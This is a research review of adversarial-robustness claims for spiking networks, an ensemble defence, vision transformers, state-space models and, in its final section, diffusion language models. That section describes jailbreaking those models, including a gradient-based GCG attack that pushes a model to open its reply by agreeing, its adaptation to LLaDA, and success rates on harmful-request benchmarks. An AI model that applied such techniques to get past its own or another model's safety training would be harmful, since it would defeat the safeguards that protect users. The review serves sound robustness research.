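The output $O$ is a step. On either side of the threshold it is flat, so its slope is zero, and at the threshold it jumps, so it has no slope at all. An attacker who computes the exact gradient therefore learns nothing about which way to change the pixels. The surrogate gradient that developers use in training replaces the missing slope only in the backward calculation, and the network still fires in all-or-nothing spikes when it processes an image. One common choice comes from the arctangent:

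$$\frac{dO}{dV} \approx \frac{1}{1+\pi^2(V-\vartheta)^2}$$

For a neuron exactly at the threshold this gives 1, and for a neuron 0.6 away it gives 0.22. Another common surrogate is a rectangle, which might give 1 within 0.5 of the threshold and 0 elsewhere, so the neuron 0.6 away would contribute nothing to the gradient. Neither surrogate gives the true slope, and the choice between them doesn't affect how the finished network processes an image.

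Early studies reported that spiking networks were harder to attack. In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023) trace two of these claims to work by Sharmin and colleagues in 2019 and 2020. The first is that spiking networks trained directly with surrogate gradients are more robust than those converted from conventional networks, and the second is that spiking networks withstand black-box attacks better than conventional networks do. Özdenizci and Legenstein object that such studies attacked each network with the same surrogate gradient used to train it.

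A surrogate that works well for training can work poorly for an attack. Training works with quite different surrogates, as Xu and colleagues note, but an attacker needs an accurate gradient for the pixels of a particular image. To test this, they ran the same attack with several surrogates, changing each pixel by at most 0.031. The table gives attack success rates for an undefended network and for two networks trained with HIRE, an adversarial training method for spiking networks.

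| Surrogate used in the attack | Undefended, CIFAR-10 | HIRE, CIFAR-10 | HIRE, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 94.6% | 91.1% | 95.4% |
| Error function | 90.6% | 80.7% | 95.8% |
| Rectangle | 75.1% | 69.1% | 94.9% |
| Piecewise exponential | 19.6% | 31.3% | 26.2% |
| Fast sigmoid | 17.4% | 93.6% | 80.8% |
| HIRE's own | not tested | 98.5% | 68.0% |

A tester who chose the fast sigmoid would have concluded that the undefended network resists more than 80% of attacks, when it resists at most 5.4%. No surrogate is a safe default. The fast sigmoid was the weakest choice against the undefended network but one of the strongest against HIRE on CIFAR-10. HIRE's own surrogate was the best attack on CIFAR-10 but failed on almost a third of the images on CIFAR-100.

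Özdenizci and Legenstein addressed this by attacking each image with a set of surrogates and counting it as broken if any of them worked. They tested SNN-RAT, then the leading robust training method for spiking networks. With only the training surrogate, SNN-RAT kept 21.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which matched the published figure. With the full set it kept 13.47%, a relative drop of 36%. A stronger attack algorithm lowered it to 7.69%.

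An attacker can also fit the surrogate to the network under attack. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) sets the surrogate's width based on the spread of the network's membrane potentials. If most neurons are far from the threshold, a narrow surrogate gives nearly all of them a slope of zero, so the attack uses a wide one. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded 28.23% of the time with the surrogate used in training and 62.16% with the fitted one. Resistance therefore fell from 71.77% to 37.84%, a relative loss of 47%.

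In the same paper, a one-step attack on the undefended version of that network succeeded 52.36% of the time with the training surrogate and 79.56% with the fitted one. With a multi-step attack the gap nearly vanished, at 99.81% and 100%. The undefended network in the table above was also vulnerable, with a 90.6% attack success rate using the error function, which comes from the work that introduced that network. So spikes alone provide hardly any white-box protection at this perturbation size, and a competent attack with the ordinary surrogate is often enough to show it. The larger errors in measured robustness occur with networks that also had adversarial training, where a bad surrogate makes a modest defence look strong.

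Even an attack designed for spiking networks can fail on a new one. *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) presents an attack that calculates gradients from how often neurons fire instead of from individual spikes, and concludes that a common type of spiking network "is not secure". When the 2025 study ran this attack on a spiking transformer trained on ImageNet, it succeeded 2.84% of the time, compared with 99.89% for an attack using the plain training surrogate. Testing with the specialised attack alone would have made the transformer look almost invulnerable.

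The most recent work goes further and gives each neuron its own surrogate. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, start from a trade-off. A sharp surrogate is closer to the real step but close to zero for most neurons, while a broad one gives every neuron a usable slope but describes the wrong function. They measure the problem by the share of the surrogate's area that lies closer to the threshold than the neuron does. This share approaches 1 as the gradient vanishes. To keep its average below a chosen limit, they set the sharpness to

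$$\alpha = \frac{\omega}{\mathbb{E}|V-\vartheta|}$$

where the average is over the steps of the attack and $\omega$ follows from the limit. For a limit of 0.87 and an arctangent surrogate, $\omega$ is about 3.1. A neuron that typically sits 0.1 from its threshold then gets a sharpness of 31, and one that sits 1 away gets 3.1.

Wang and colleagues also found that standard attacks on robust spiking networks were still improving after hundreds of steps, so they wrote a new search procedure with an adaptive step size. They conclude that the robustness of current spiking networks "has been significantly overestimated". They presented this work in June 2026 at CVPR, a major computer-vision conference, so researchers are still finding that earlier attacks were too weak.

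Özdenizci and Legenstein converted conventional networks into spiking ones, which allows a useful comparison between the two. Against a random search that could only query the model, the spiking versions held up better than the conventional original after about 1,000 queries, as Sharmin and colleagues had claimed. But the spiking versions did worse against white-box attacks. One conventional network kept 16.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, while its spiking version kept 9.19% under the strongest of the adapted attacks. The attacks weren't identical, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but there's no sign that spikes helped. The spiking versions may have done better against the random search only because small changes to an image often leave the spikes unchanged, which gives the search little information to guide it.

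The evidence that random input coding adds robustness is stronger. Some spiking networks receive each pixel as randomly on or off at each time step, with brighter pixels on more often. Özdenizci and Legenstein tested one such network, with no adversarial training, on a dataset of 200 types of object. It kept 11.88% accuracy under attack, compared with 0.05% for an undefended spiking network that received the image directly and 19.67% for their best adversarially trained one. A real effect is plausible, because random noise does protect classifiers in randomized smoothing. However, the network also used an unusual form of normalisation, which could explain some of the difference, and it is easy to test models with random components using attacks that are too weak.

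### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" classifier in 2024 as a defence, so its resistance was never incidental, but it belongs here because the protection was supposed to come from the model's structure. They reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, figures that would have been remarkable if they had held up. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues describe the design and then attack it in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024).

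The model makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise and other random changes, and processes the copies together. Separate small classifiers at several intermediate layers each use that layer's features to score every class, so the model's answer doesn't rely only on the last layer.

A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' scores. It shifts each layer's scores so that the highest is 0, then shifts each class's scores so that the highest across the layers is 0. Each class's final score is its third-highest across the layers. One very confident layer therefore can't decide the outcome, and an attacker presumably has to fool several layers at several resolutions at once.

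The most persuasive evidence was that features of a cat appear when a blank image is changed by following the model's gradient towards "cat", with no limit on the size of the change. With an ordinary classifier, the result usually looks like noise. This seemed to show that the gradients worked, which made gradient masking unlikely. It also suggested that the model relied on the same features as people, as robust models often do. The model had also passed AutoAttack.

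Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the original evaluation could have detected a failure. They replaced the model's last layer with one built so that every image had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack, which found the adversarial example only 60% of the time. They also plotted the loss around an image and found many spikes, most of which disappeared when they turned off the randomness.

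They then trained the model with the published code and strengthened the attack in stages. In the main step, they built adversarial examples on a copy of the model that took a simple average instead of using CrossMax, then tested them on the original model.

| Attack (each adds to the one above, from the third row) | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
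| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging, different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this attack with a second adaptive one cut accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100, removing 82% and 72% of the model's resistance, respectively. Adversarial examples built without CrossMax fooled the full model much more often than examples built on it directly, so CrossMax was mostly making such examples harder to find.

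Zhang and colleagues report that on CIFAR-100, AutoAttack had a success rate of at most 52% and their own adaptive attack had one of over 85%. These figures include the 36% of images that the model misclassified without any attack, so the 52% overstates AutoAttack's effectiveness. AutoAttack removed about a quarter of the model's original accuracy, and the adaptive attack removed almost four fifths.

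This evidence is limited because each figure comes from 100 test images and the models had no adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported higher robustness for adversarially trained versions, but they didn't release those. The first version of the re-evaluation also ran the attack in stages and mistakenly measured each stage's perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total could be ten times the permitted size. Fort found the error, and the figures above are from the corrected version. As a safeguard, Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images to disk and check them with a separate program.

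### What the arguments from biology were worth

An analogy with the brain explains a network's robustness only if the copied feature is what makes brains robust and does the same job in the network. The capsule argument fails the second condition, at least for routing. On CIFAR-10, reducing routing to a single pass made the network more robust to one attack and less robust to another, and the best attack bypassed routing altogether. The claim that capsules keep track of position and angle has more support, but it mainly concerns rotated and shifted images. Even there, Marchisio and colleagues found that DeepCaps beat the ResNet on transformed CIFAR-10 images (78.66% to 75.84%) but lost to it on transformed digits (87.60% to 96.39%).

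Spiking networks are hard to evaluate because the spikes that make them resemble biological neurons also remove the gradient. A network could resist gradient attacks because spikes filter out small disturbances, as the biological analogy suggests, or because the attacker is using a poor surrogate for the gradient. Early tests couldn't separate these explanations. Later tests mostly support the second, though random input coding may be an exception.

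Ensemble Everything Everywhere had better evidence than an analogy, because its gradients produced recognisable pictures of cats. But those pictures came from changes of unlimited size, so they show little about whether a tiny change can alter the classifier's answer. An earlier defence, ME-Net, also had interpretable gradients and low robustness. Zhang and colleagues accept that arguments from human vision can help build intuition for a defence, but consider them "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness".

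If the analogies are right, the model should resist small perturbations however the attacker finds them, which gradient masking alone would not imply. Michels and colleagues' boundary attack is a fair test of this for capsules because it uses no gradients. On CIFAR-10, it fooled the capsule network with an average perturbation of 0.72, about half the 1.38 it needed for the convolutional network.

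## Are vision transformers harder to fool than convolutional networks?

Vision transformers are about as easy to fool as convolutional networks when the attack is strong and both have had comparable training. Several studies in 2021 found transformers more robust, but most of those studies used tiny perturbations or compared models that differed in size and training. Architecture affects robustness, but the choice between attention and convolution seems to matter less than details such as depth and the activation function.

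### How a vision transformer works

A convolutional network slides small filters, often three pixels by three, across the image. Each unit in the early layers responds only to a small neighbourhood, so the network needs many layers to combine information from distant parts of the image.

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. An image 224 pixels wide with patches 16 pixels wide gives 14 × 14 = 196 of them. The model turns each patch into a vector and stacks the vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$. It multiplies $X$ by three learned matrices to get queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, then mixes the patches by attention:

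$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of each key. Each entry of $QK^\top$ measures how well one patch's query matches another patch's key. The softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, so a patch's new vector is a weighted average of the values of all the patches. Even in the first layer, any patch can affect any other.

Researchers had two reasons to think vision transformers would be harder to fool than convolutional networks. Standard attacks tend to add fine-grained noise, and convolutional networks seem to rely on fine detail more than transformers do. Convolutional filters also respond to a pattern wherever it appears, so an attacker can repeat a misleading pattern all over the image.

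Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, illustrated the second idea with three small networks trained on just two images, one with a vertical stripe and one with a horizontal stripe. Fooling the convolutional network took a perturbation of length 12.55, made up of stripes repeated across the whole image, while fooling the transformer took one of length 27.82. Two images are too few for this to be much of a test.

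### The advantage found in 2021

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked transformers and convolutional networks on 1,000 ImageNet images and concluded that transformers were more robust, but their detailed results are more mixed. Against a multi-step attack that could change each pixel by one brightness level out of 255, ResNets held up about as well as the largest plain transformer and better than the medium-sized one. Unlike the convolutional networks, the plain transformers had also been pretrained on a much larger dataset.

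Benz and colleagues' figures make it possible to separate the effect of the extra data. The table gives the share of images each model got wrong under a 20-step attack.

| Largest change per pixel, in brightness levels | Transformer (ViT-B/16), extra data | Transformer, ImageNet only | ResNet-50, extra data | ResNet-50, ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.3% | 14.4% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
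| 0.1 | 22.6% | 29.2% | 39.4% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 63.6% | 68.3% | 90.2% | 86.3% |
| 0.5 | 86.5% | 87.1% | 97.0% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 97.5% | 96.8% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 100% |

The transformer did better even without the extra data, so the data can't be the whole explanation. But its lead was almost gone when the changes to the image reached one brightness level, and had disappeared at three. Ordinary image files store only whole brightness levels, so saving the picture would usually erase a change of 0.3. Benz and colleagues also acknowledge that it's nearly impossible to rule out other differences between publicly available models, such as the rest of the training recipe.

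In their tests, the gradient-free boundary attack needed an average perturbation of 3.98 for the transformer and 1.74 for ResNet-50, so gradient masking can't explain the difference. But the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack needed only 0.468 and 0.371. Both models therefore had much smaller adversarial examples, and most of the transformer's apparent lead arose because the boundary attack was worse at finding them for the transformer than for ResNet-50.

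Stronger attacks at ordinary perturbation sizes removed the transformers' lead. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, tested transformers, ResNets and Big Transfer models, which are large convolutional networks pretrained on extra data. The attacks could change each pixel by about eight brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet. Two of the six attacks reduced every model to 0% accuracy. Under the one-step attack on CIFAR-10, one Big Transfer model kept 85.2% accuracy and the best transformer kept 56.3%, so a tester who used only that attack would have concluded that convolutional networks were harder to fool.

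### Attacks that don't transfer between families

Mahmood and colleagues did find one difference that looked useful: adversarial examples built on a convolutional network rarely fooled a transformer. They took images that both models classified correctly, altered them to fool one model, and counted how often the altered images fooled the other. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results. Where the same model appears in both positions, the attack was tested on a separately trained copy.

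| Attack built on | Fooled transformer (ViT-L/16) | Fooled Big Transfer (BiT-50) | Fooled ResNet-164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (ViT-L/16) | 89.6% | 42.5% | 14.8% |
| Big Transfer (BiT-50) | 5.7% | 100% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-56 | 5.3% | 22.5% | 87.2% |

Poor transfer evidently doesn't require a switch from convolution to attention, since attacks built on the Big Transfer model did almost as badly against ResNet-164, and both models are convolutional. On ImageNet, attacks didn't even transfer reliably between two versions of the same transformer that took images of different sizes, succeeding 64.5% of the time in one direction and 43.4% in the other.

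*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) provides more evidence of this. The models tested included ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows several design features from transformers, and Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. One-step attacks built on a small ConvNeXt left Swin with 67.06% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 77.96%. The attacks therefore transferred better to a transformer than to another convolutional network.

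Mahmood and colleagues asked whether a defender could exploit the poor transfer of attacks between models by combining a transformer with a Big Transfer model and choosing one at random for each image. On ImageNet, an attack designed against the transformer alone succeeded every time against the transformer but only 26.3% of the time against the Big Transfer model. The expected success rate against the pair is the average, 63.15%, which would leave 36.85% robust accuracy.

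That calculation assumes the attacker targets only one model. Mahmood and colleagues instead built each perturbation from a combined gradient:

$$G = \sum_{k}\alpha_k\,\nabla_x L_k + \sum_{v}\alpha_v\,\phi_v \odot \nabla_x L_v$$

The first sum covers the convolutional networks and the second covers the transformers. The weights $\alpha$ let the attacker balance the models. The map $\phi_v$ tracks attention through all the layers of a transformer, and multiplying by it pixel by pixel ($\odot$) emphasizes the parts of the image with the most influence. At each step the attacker moves the pixels in the direction of the sign of $G$, so a single image can fool both kinds of model.

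The combined attack succeeded 91.8% of the time on ImageNet, leaving robust accuracy at 8.2%, about 78% lower than the predicted 36.85%. The attack's gain was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where it succeeded 74.0% of the time, compared with the roughly 70% that the same averaging predicts for an attack on the transformer alone.

Against black-box attackers, the ensemble did much better. One attacker had all the CIFAR-10 training data, could query the ensemble, and trained a substitute transformer. The ensemble kept 57% accuracy, 26.2 points more than a single model. Against another attack, which used up to 10,000 queries per image, the ensemble gained 66.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 32.1 on ImageNet. Some of this improvement may come from choosing the model at random, which can disrupt a search that depends on consistent answers. A fairer test would also give the attacker a substitute model from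 each family. The protection depends on keeping the models private.

### A matched comparison

The most careful comparison is *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021). Earlier studies had often compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, to a transformer with about 86 million. Bai and colleagues chose DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million, and trained both models for 100 passes through ImageNet. The two models were almost equally accurate on clean images, with ResNet-50 at 76.9% and DeiT-S at 76.8%.

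Without adversarial training, the transformer was slightly more accurate than ResNet-50 under AutoAttack (22.1% versus 17.8%) when each pixel could change by up to 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness level. At four brightness levels, a more common limit, both models' accuracy fell to zero.

Bai and colleagues then trained both models on adversarial examples. DeiT-S at first reached only about 4% robust accuracy under a five-step attack, because the adversarial examples were combined with heavy data augmentation (random distortions and mixtures of the training images). Introducing the augmentation gradually over the first ten passes through the training data raised its robust accuracy to about 44%. DeiT-S was now clearly more robust than ResNet-50, so they looked for the part of its design or training that was responsible.

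Giving ResNet-50 the transformer's optimiser made training collapse, and adding the transformer's augmentation made it unstable, but changing the activation function worked. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero, and this jump is known to weaken adversarial training. DeiT-S uses GELU, a smooth function of similar shape.

| Model after adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Under a 100-step attack | Under AutoAttack |
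|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

Changing the activation function closed a nine-point gap between the convolutional network and the transformer. An activation function is part of the model's computation, so the gap had an architectural cause unrelated to attention, although Bai and colleagues describe the change as giving the convolutional network the transformer's training recipe.

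"Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?" traced one gap in robustness to training rather than architecture. The attack pasted small textured patches over up to 10% of the image. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy under this attack, while ResNet-50 kept only 19.7%. But DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, which resembles the attack because it pastes part of one training image into another. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and adding a second kind of augmentation raised it to 52.4%.

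### Naturally shifted images

The transformer was still more accurate on unattacked images that differed from the training data. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult real photographs, DeiT-S scored 12.2% and ResNet-50 scored 3.2%. The best training recipe that Bai and colleagues found for ResNet-50 raised its score to only 6.3%, and training it to imitate DeiT-S raised its score to only 5.2%. DeiT-S scored 10.9% after being trained to imitate a ResNet-50 that scored 4.5%.

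Bai and colleagues concluded that attention mattered most. Two of them and other colleagues later disputed this in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022). They kept the networks convolutional but cut the input into patches, used larger filters, and removed some activation and normalisation layers. All the models were similar in size and used the transformer's training recipe.

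The best of these networks beat DeiT-S by 4.0 points on artistic renderings of ImageNet objects and by 3.9 on sketches. In one design, patches alone raised accuracy on images with altered textures from 10.6% to 17.0%, compared with 16.2% for DeiT-S. Wang and colleagues didn't test on ImageNet-A, so the transformer's advantage there may still stand. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Always More Robust Than Convolutional Neural Networks?*, had also questioned whether transformers are inherently better on shifted data.

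### Attacks designed for transformers

If attention lets any patch affect every other, an attacker may need to corrupt only a few patches. Fu and colleagues designed the Patch-Fool attack around this idea in 2022. Du, Li and Xu ran it on 2,500 ImageNet images in *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024). With one of 196 patches attacked, accuracy was 6.6% for DeiT-S and 25.4% for the larger DeiT-B. With four patches attacked, about 2% of the image, both fell to zero. The three Swin models, which use local attention, scored between 40.3% and 52.6% with one patch attacked and between 2.2% and 6.0% with four.

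DeiT-S had kept 47.7% accuracy in Bai and colleagues' textured-patch test, even though those patches could cover five times as much of the image as Patch-Fool's. The tests used different images and separately trained models, and Patch-Fool is a white-box attack while the textured-patch attack is black-box, so comparing the results can't show what share of its resistance DeiT-S lost. Still, the textured-patch result was clearly a poor guide to how a transformer handles corrupted patches in general. Du and colleagues tested no convolutional networks with Patch-Fool, so their figures don't show which family is more vulnerable to it.

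Patch attacks usually leave visible marks. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, looked for a less visible attack that would suit transformers. They suspected that standard attacks were unfair to convolutional networks because they mainly disturb fine detail. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, with a magnitude $M$ for the strength of each wave and a phase $\phi$ for its position:

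$$\mathcal{F}\{X\} = M e^{j\phi}$$

Kim and colleagues wrote attacks that changed an image's magnitudes, phases or pixels, and compared them at equal image quality. Pixel changes worked best against ResNets, and phase changes against most of the transformers. At the stronger settings, where most attacks succeeded, transformers were at least as robust as ResNets to pixel changes but more vulnerable to changes in magnitude and phase. This pattern did not hold for very small distortions, where some transformers did about as well as the ResNets.

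The exception was DeiT-S, which was more vulnerable to pixel changes. It was trained partly to imitate a convolutional network, and a version trained without that step behaved like the other transformers. The original ranking of the two families therefore depended on which attack people used.

The frequency explanation is less certain than the result it is meant to explain. Kim and colleagues found that phase attacks on ResNet-50 mainly changed fine detail, while Aldahdooh and colleagues reported that pixel attacks on ResNets concentrated on broad, low-frequency structure. The attacks differed, but it's hard to see how both findings could support the same account of what convolutional networks rely on.

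### Architecture under adversarial training

The tie between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S doesn't mean that all architectures are equally robust. In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained more than 150 models on ImageNet to see which design choices make adversarially trained models more robust. Bigger models tend to be more robust, so the researchers held model size at about 26 million parameters, the same as ResNet-50.

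The researchers started from ResNet-50 and added changes one at a time, keeping those that helped. The table gives accuracy after a fast form of adversarial training, measured under a ten-step attack that could change each pixel by up to four brightness levels.

| Design after each change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.43% |
| More layers, mostly in the third of four stages, and narrower ones | 33.33% |
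| Filters split into two groups | 33.94% |
| Wider first layer and later reduction of image size | 34.86% |
| Blocks that rescale each feature channel (squeeze-and-excitation) | 36.61% |
| Smooth activation function (SiLU) in place of ReLU | 39.48% |
| One fewer normalisation layer per block | 39.88% |

The extra depth and the new activation function each added almost three points. With a slower and more thorough form of adversarial training, the final design kept 44.14% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 34.96% for ResNet-50 and 38.14% for a wider ResNet with 69 million parameters.

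Transformers also vary widely. DeiT-S kept 35.50% in the same comparison, while XCiT-S12, a transformer of the same size as the new design, kept 41.78%. At about 104 million parameters, the largest RobArch model kept 48.94% and its XCiT counterpart 47.60%. The best models of each family therefore differ by one to two and a half points, compared with the nine points between two convolutional networks of equal size. RobArch and XCiT also used different training recipes, which alone could explain the remaining gap.

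Bai and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 kept 26.41% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same perturbation limit, and the ResNet-50 in Peng and colleagues' comparison kept 34.96%. Both used ReLU, so better adversarial training added about eight and a half points, nearly as much as the whole redesign. The benefit of switching to GELU may be smaller when the training is thorough.

Designs that help with shifted images don't always help against attacks. Wang and colleagues gained accuracy on shifted images by removing activation layers, but Peng and colleagues found that removing them severely reduced adversarial robustness. AutoAttack is a fixed suite of attacks, and Peng and colleagues didn't report an attack designed for their models. Their 9.18-point gain is still more credible than the capsule or spiking results, because it adds to the gains from adversarial training and comes from fairly ordinary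 components.

### Visual state-space models

State-space models are the newest challenger to transformers in vision. They read the patches as a sequence and carry information forward in a state $h$, which they update at each patch:

$$h_t = \bar{A}h_{t-1} + \bar{B}x_t, \qquad y_t = Ch_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the current patch and $y_t$ is the output. In Mamba models, the network calculates $B$, $C$ and a step size $\Delta$ from the input, while $A$ is a learned constant. The step size controls how $A$ and $B$ become the matrices $\bar{A}$ and $\bar{B}$ in the update. VMamba, a version for images, scans the patches in four directions. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of patches, whereas standard attention compares every pair.

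Du and colleagues reported that VMamba, a state-space model, was more robust than transformers. Under a five-step attack that could change each pixel by only one brightness level, the smallest VMamba kept 28.3% accuracy and the smallest Swin transformer kept 7.3%. The larger "base" versions kept 33.8% and 21.6%. But when Malik and colleagues allowed eight levels and 20 steps, almost every model, including state-space models, fell to nearly zero accuracy. With a one-step attack at the same eight-level limit, the smallest VMamba was still more accurate than the smallest Swin (42.90% against 28.86%), but the base VMamba was less accurate than the base Swin (51.24% against 54.76%).

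VMamba also did better than Swin under Patch-Fool, keeping between 50.7% and 59.9% accuracy with one patch under attack. But Patch-Fool exploits attention, which VMamba doesn't have, so this result comes from testing a new architecture against an established attack designed for a different one.

Du and colleagues tried to explain VMamba's robustness by blocking the gradient through one parameter at a time and repeating the five-step attack. Blocking $A$ changed nothing because $A$ doesn't depend on the image, which means no gradient flows from the output to the pixels through it. They instead took the result as a sign that attacks struggle to estimate $A$'s gradient.

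Blocking the gradient of $\Delta$ made the attack stronger on every model except the smallest. The base VMamba's accuracy fell by nearly a third, from 33.8% to 23.2%, which cut its lead over Swin from 12.2 points to 1.6. Du and colleagues concluded that $\Delta$ helps defend the model. But blocking a gradient doesn't change the model's decisions, so the apparent defense looks like gradient masking.

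Malik and colleagues also fine-tuned models on adversarial examples and tested them with a 100-step attack. The state-space model did best on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, but the plain transformer did better on CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller and give fewer patches. Neither study tested an attack designed around the scan or the step size. Standard attacks already reduce the accuracy of undefended models to nearly zero, so a specialized attack would add little there, but one that corrects for $\Delta$ could change the ranking of the adversarially trained models.

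## Are diffusion language models harder to jailbreak?

Diffusion language models resist some jailbreaks written for autoregressive models, but at least one older jailbreak works well on several diffusion models. Attacks suited to the diffusion design usually succeed. Researchers disagree about how much of the initial resistance comes from diffusion rather than safety training.

### How a diffusion language model writes

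In an autoregressive model, the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $c$ is a product with one factor per token, taken from left to right:

$$P(y \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} P(y_i \mid c,\, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Each token depends only on the prompt and the tokens before it, and the model never goes back to change one.

A masked diffusion model starts from an answer made up entirely of masks, which are placeholders for tokens. Then it repeats three operations:

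1. It predicts a token for every masked position, using the prompt and whatever text is already in place on either side.
2. It keeps some of these predictions, usually the ones with the highest confidence.
3. It masks the remaining positions again and goes on to the next step.

He et al. had their models write 128 tokens in 32 steps, an average of four per step. A diffusion model can finish the last sentence of an answer before the first. In practice, though, many models divide the answer into blocks and complete one block before starting the next, so they still work roughly from left to right.

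Most of the research uses a few small models that anyone can download. LLaDA has 8 billion parameters, and its developers trained it from scratch. LLaDA-1.5 is the same model with extra training on human preferences. Dream has 7 billion parameters and started from the weights of an autoregressive model. MMaDA handles images as well as text.

### Why controlling the first words is less effective

Some jailbreaks try to make the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request. They work best if the model fixes that opening before it writes the rest. A diffusion model may settle on a refusal elsewhere in the answer before it fills in the opening. Its early predictions can also change. When He and colleagues attacked LLaDA-1.5, fragments of agreement in early steps often gave way to a refusal later.

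However, *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that only masked positions can change in standard decoding, so the model can drop a prediction before keeping it but not afterwards.

To test a diffusion language model, He and colleagues used GCG, a white-box attack that uses a model's gradients to push it towards beginning its reply by agreeing to the request. The attack succeeded on 16% of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The researchers compared this with a rate of about 50% for Llama-3-8B, an autoregressive model of the same size.

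This is weak evidence that diffusion protects the model. The 50% comes from another study, so the test conditions may have differed. He and colleagues also made the comparison fairer by forcing LLaDA-1.5 to write strictly from left to right, but this took away its freedom to fill in later words first, so the 16% isn't evidence that this freedom helps. In a separate test, LLaDA-1.5 complied with 10% of the JailbreakBench requests without any attack. GCG therefore seems to have added very little, which could mean that the model is robust or that the attack is a poor match for it.

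In *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, Neyroud and Corley (2026) found some support for a poor match. They adapted GCG to LLaDA, and the quantity it optimised was a bad guide to success. In one example with ten variants, the only variant that worked had the third-worst score. The attack also took a lot of computation. An autoregressive model can calculate the probability of a given answer in one pass, but LLaDA has to estimate it by averaging over random maskings, and its developers recommend 128 samples. Most of the attempts failed, but the study was small and used little computing power, so the failures are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

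### Does each step make the answer safer?

He and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the resistance. Let $x_t$ be the distribution of the unfinished answer when $t$ steps remain, so that $x_0$ is the distribution of the finished answer. Let $S$ be the set of safe answers. They define the distance from safety as the probability of being outside this set:

$$D(x_t) = 1 - P(x_t \in S)$$

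They then assume that every step shrinks this distance by some factor $\alpha_t$, which is at least 0 and less than 1:

$$D(x_{t-1}) \le \alpha_t\, D(x_t)$$

Suppose an attack disturbs the answer with $t^*$ steps left, and the distance at that point is at most $\delta$. Applying the assumption once for each remaining step gives

$$D(x_0) \le \delta \prod_{t=1}^{t^*} \alpha_t$$

For example, suppose $\delta = 0.8$ and 20 steps are left. If every $\alpha_t$ is 0.9, the product is about 0.12 and the probability of an unsafe answer is at most 0.10. If every $\alpha_t$ is 0.99, the product is about 0.82 and the bound is 0.65, which is a weak guarantee. It would take 207 steps at 0.99 to bring the bound down to 0.10.

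More steps don't necessarily help, either. If $\alpha_t = 1 - 1/(t+1)^2$, every factor is below 1, but the product never falls below one half, so the bound stays above 0.4 however many steps there are. The strong protection that He and colleagues describe requires the factors to stay clearly below 1.

The algebra is correct, so the result depends on the assumption. He and colleagues justify it by analogy with physical accounts of diffusion, in which denoising moves a sample towards regions of high probability. They suppose that safety training has made the safe answers probable. But a jailbreak prompt is present at every step, unlike a single disturbance that later steps can smooth away. If the prompt makes a harmful answer the most probable one, denoising should move towards that answer.

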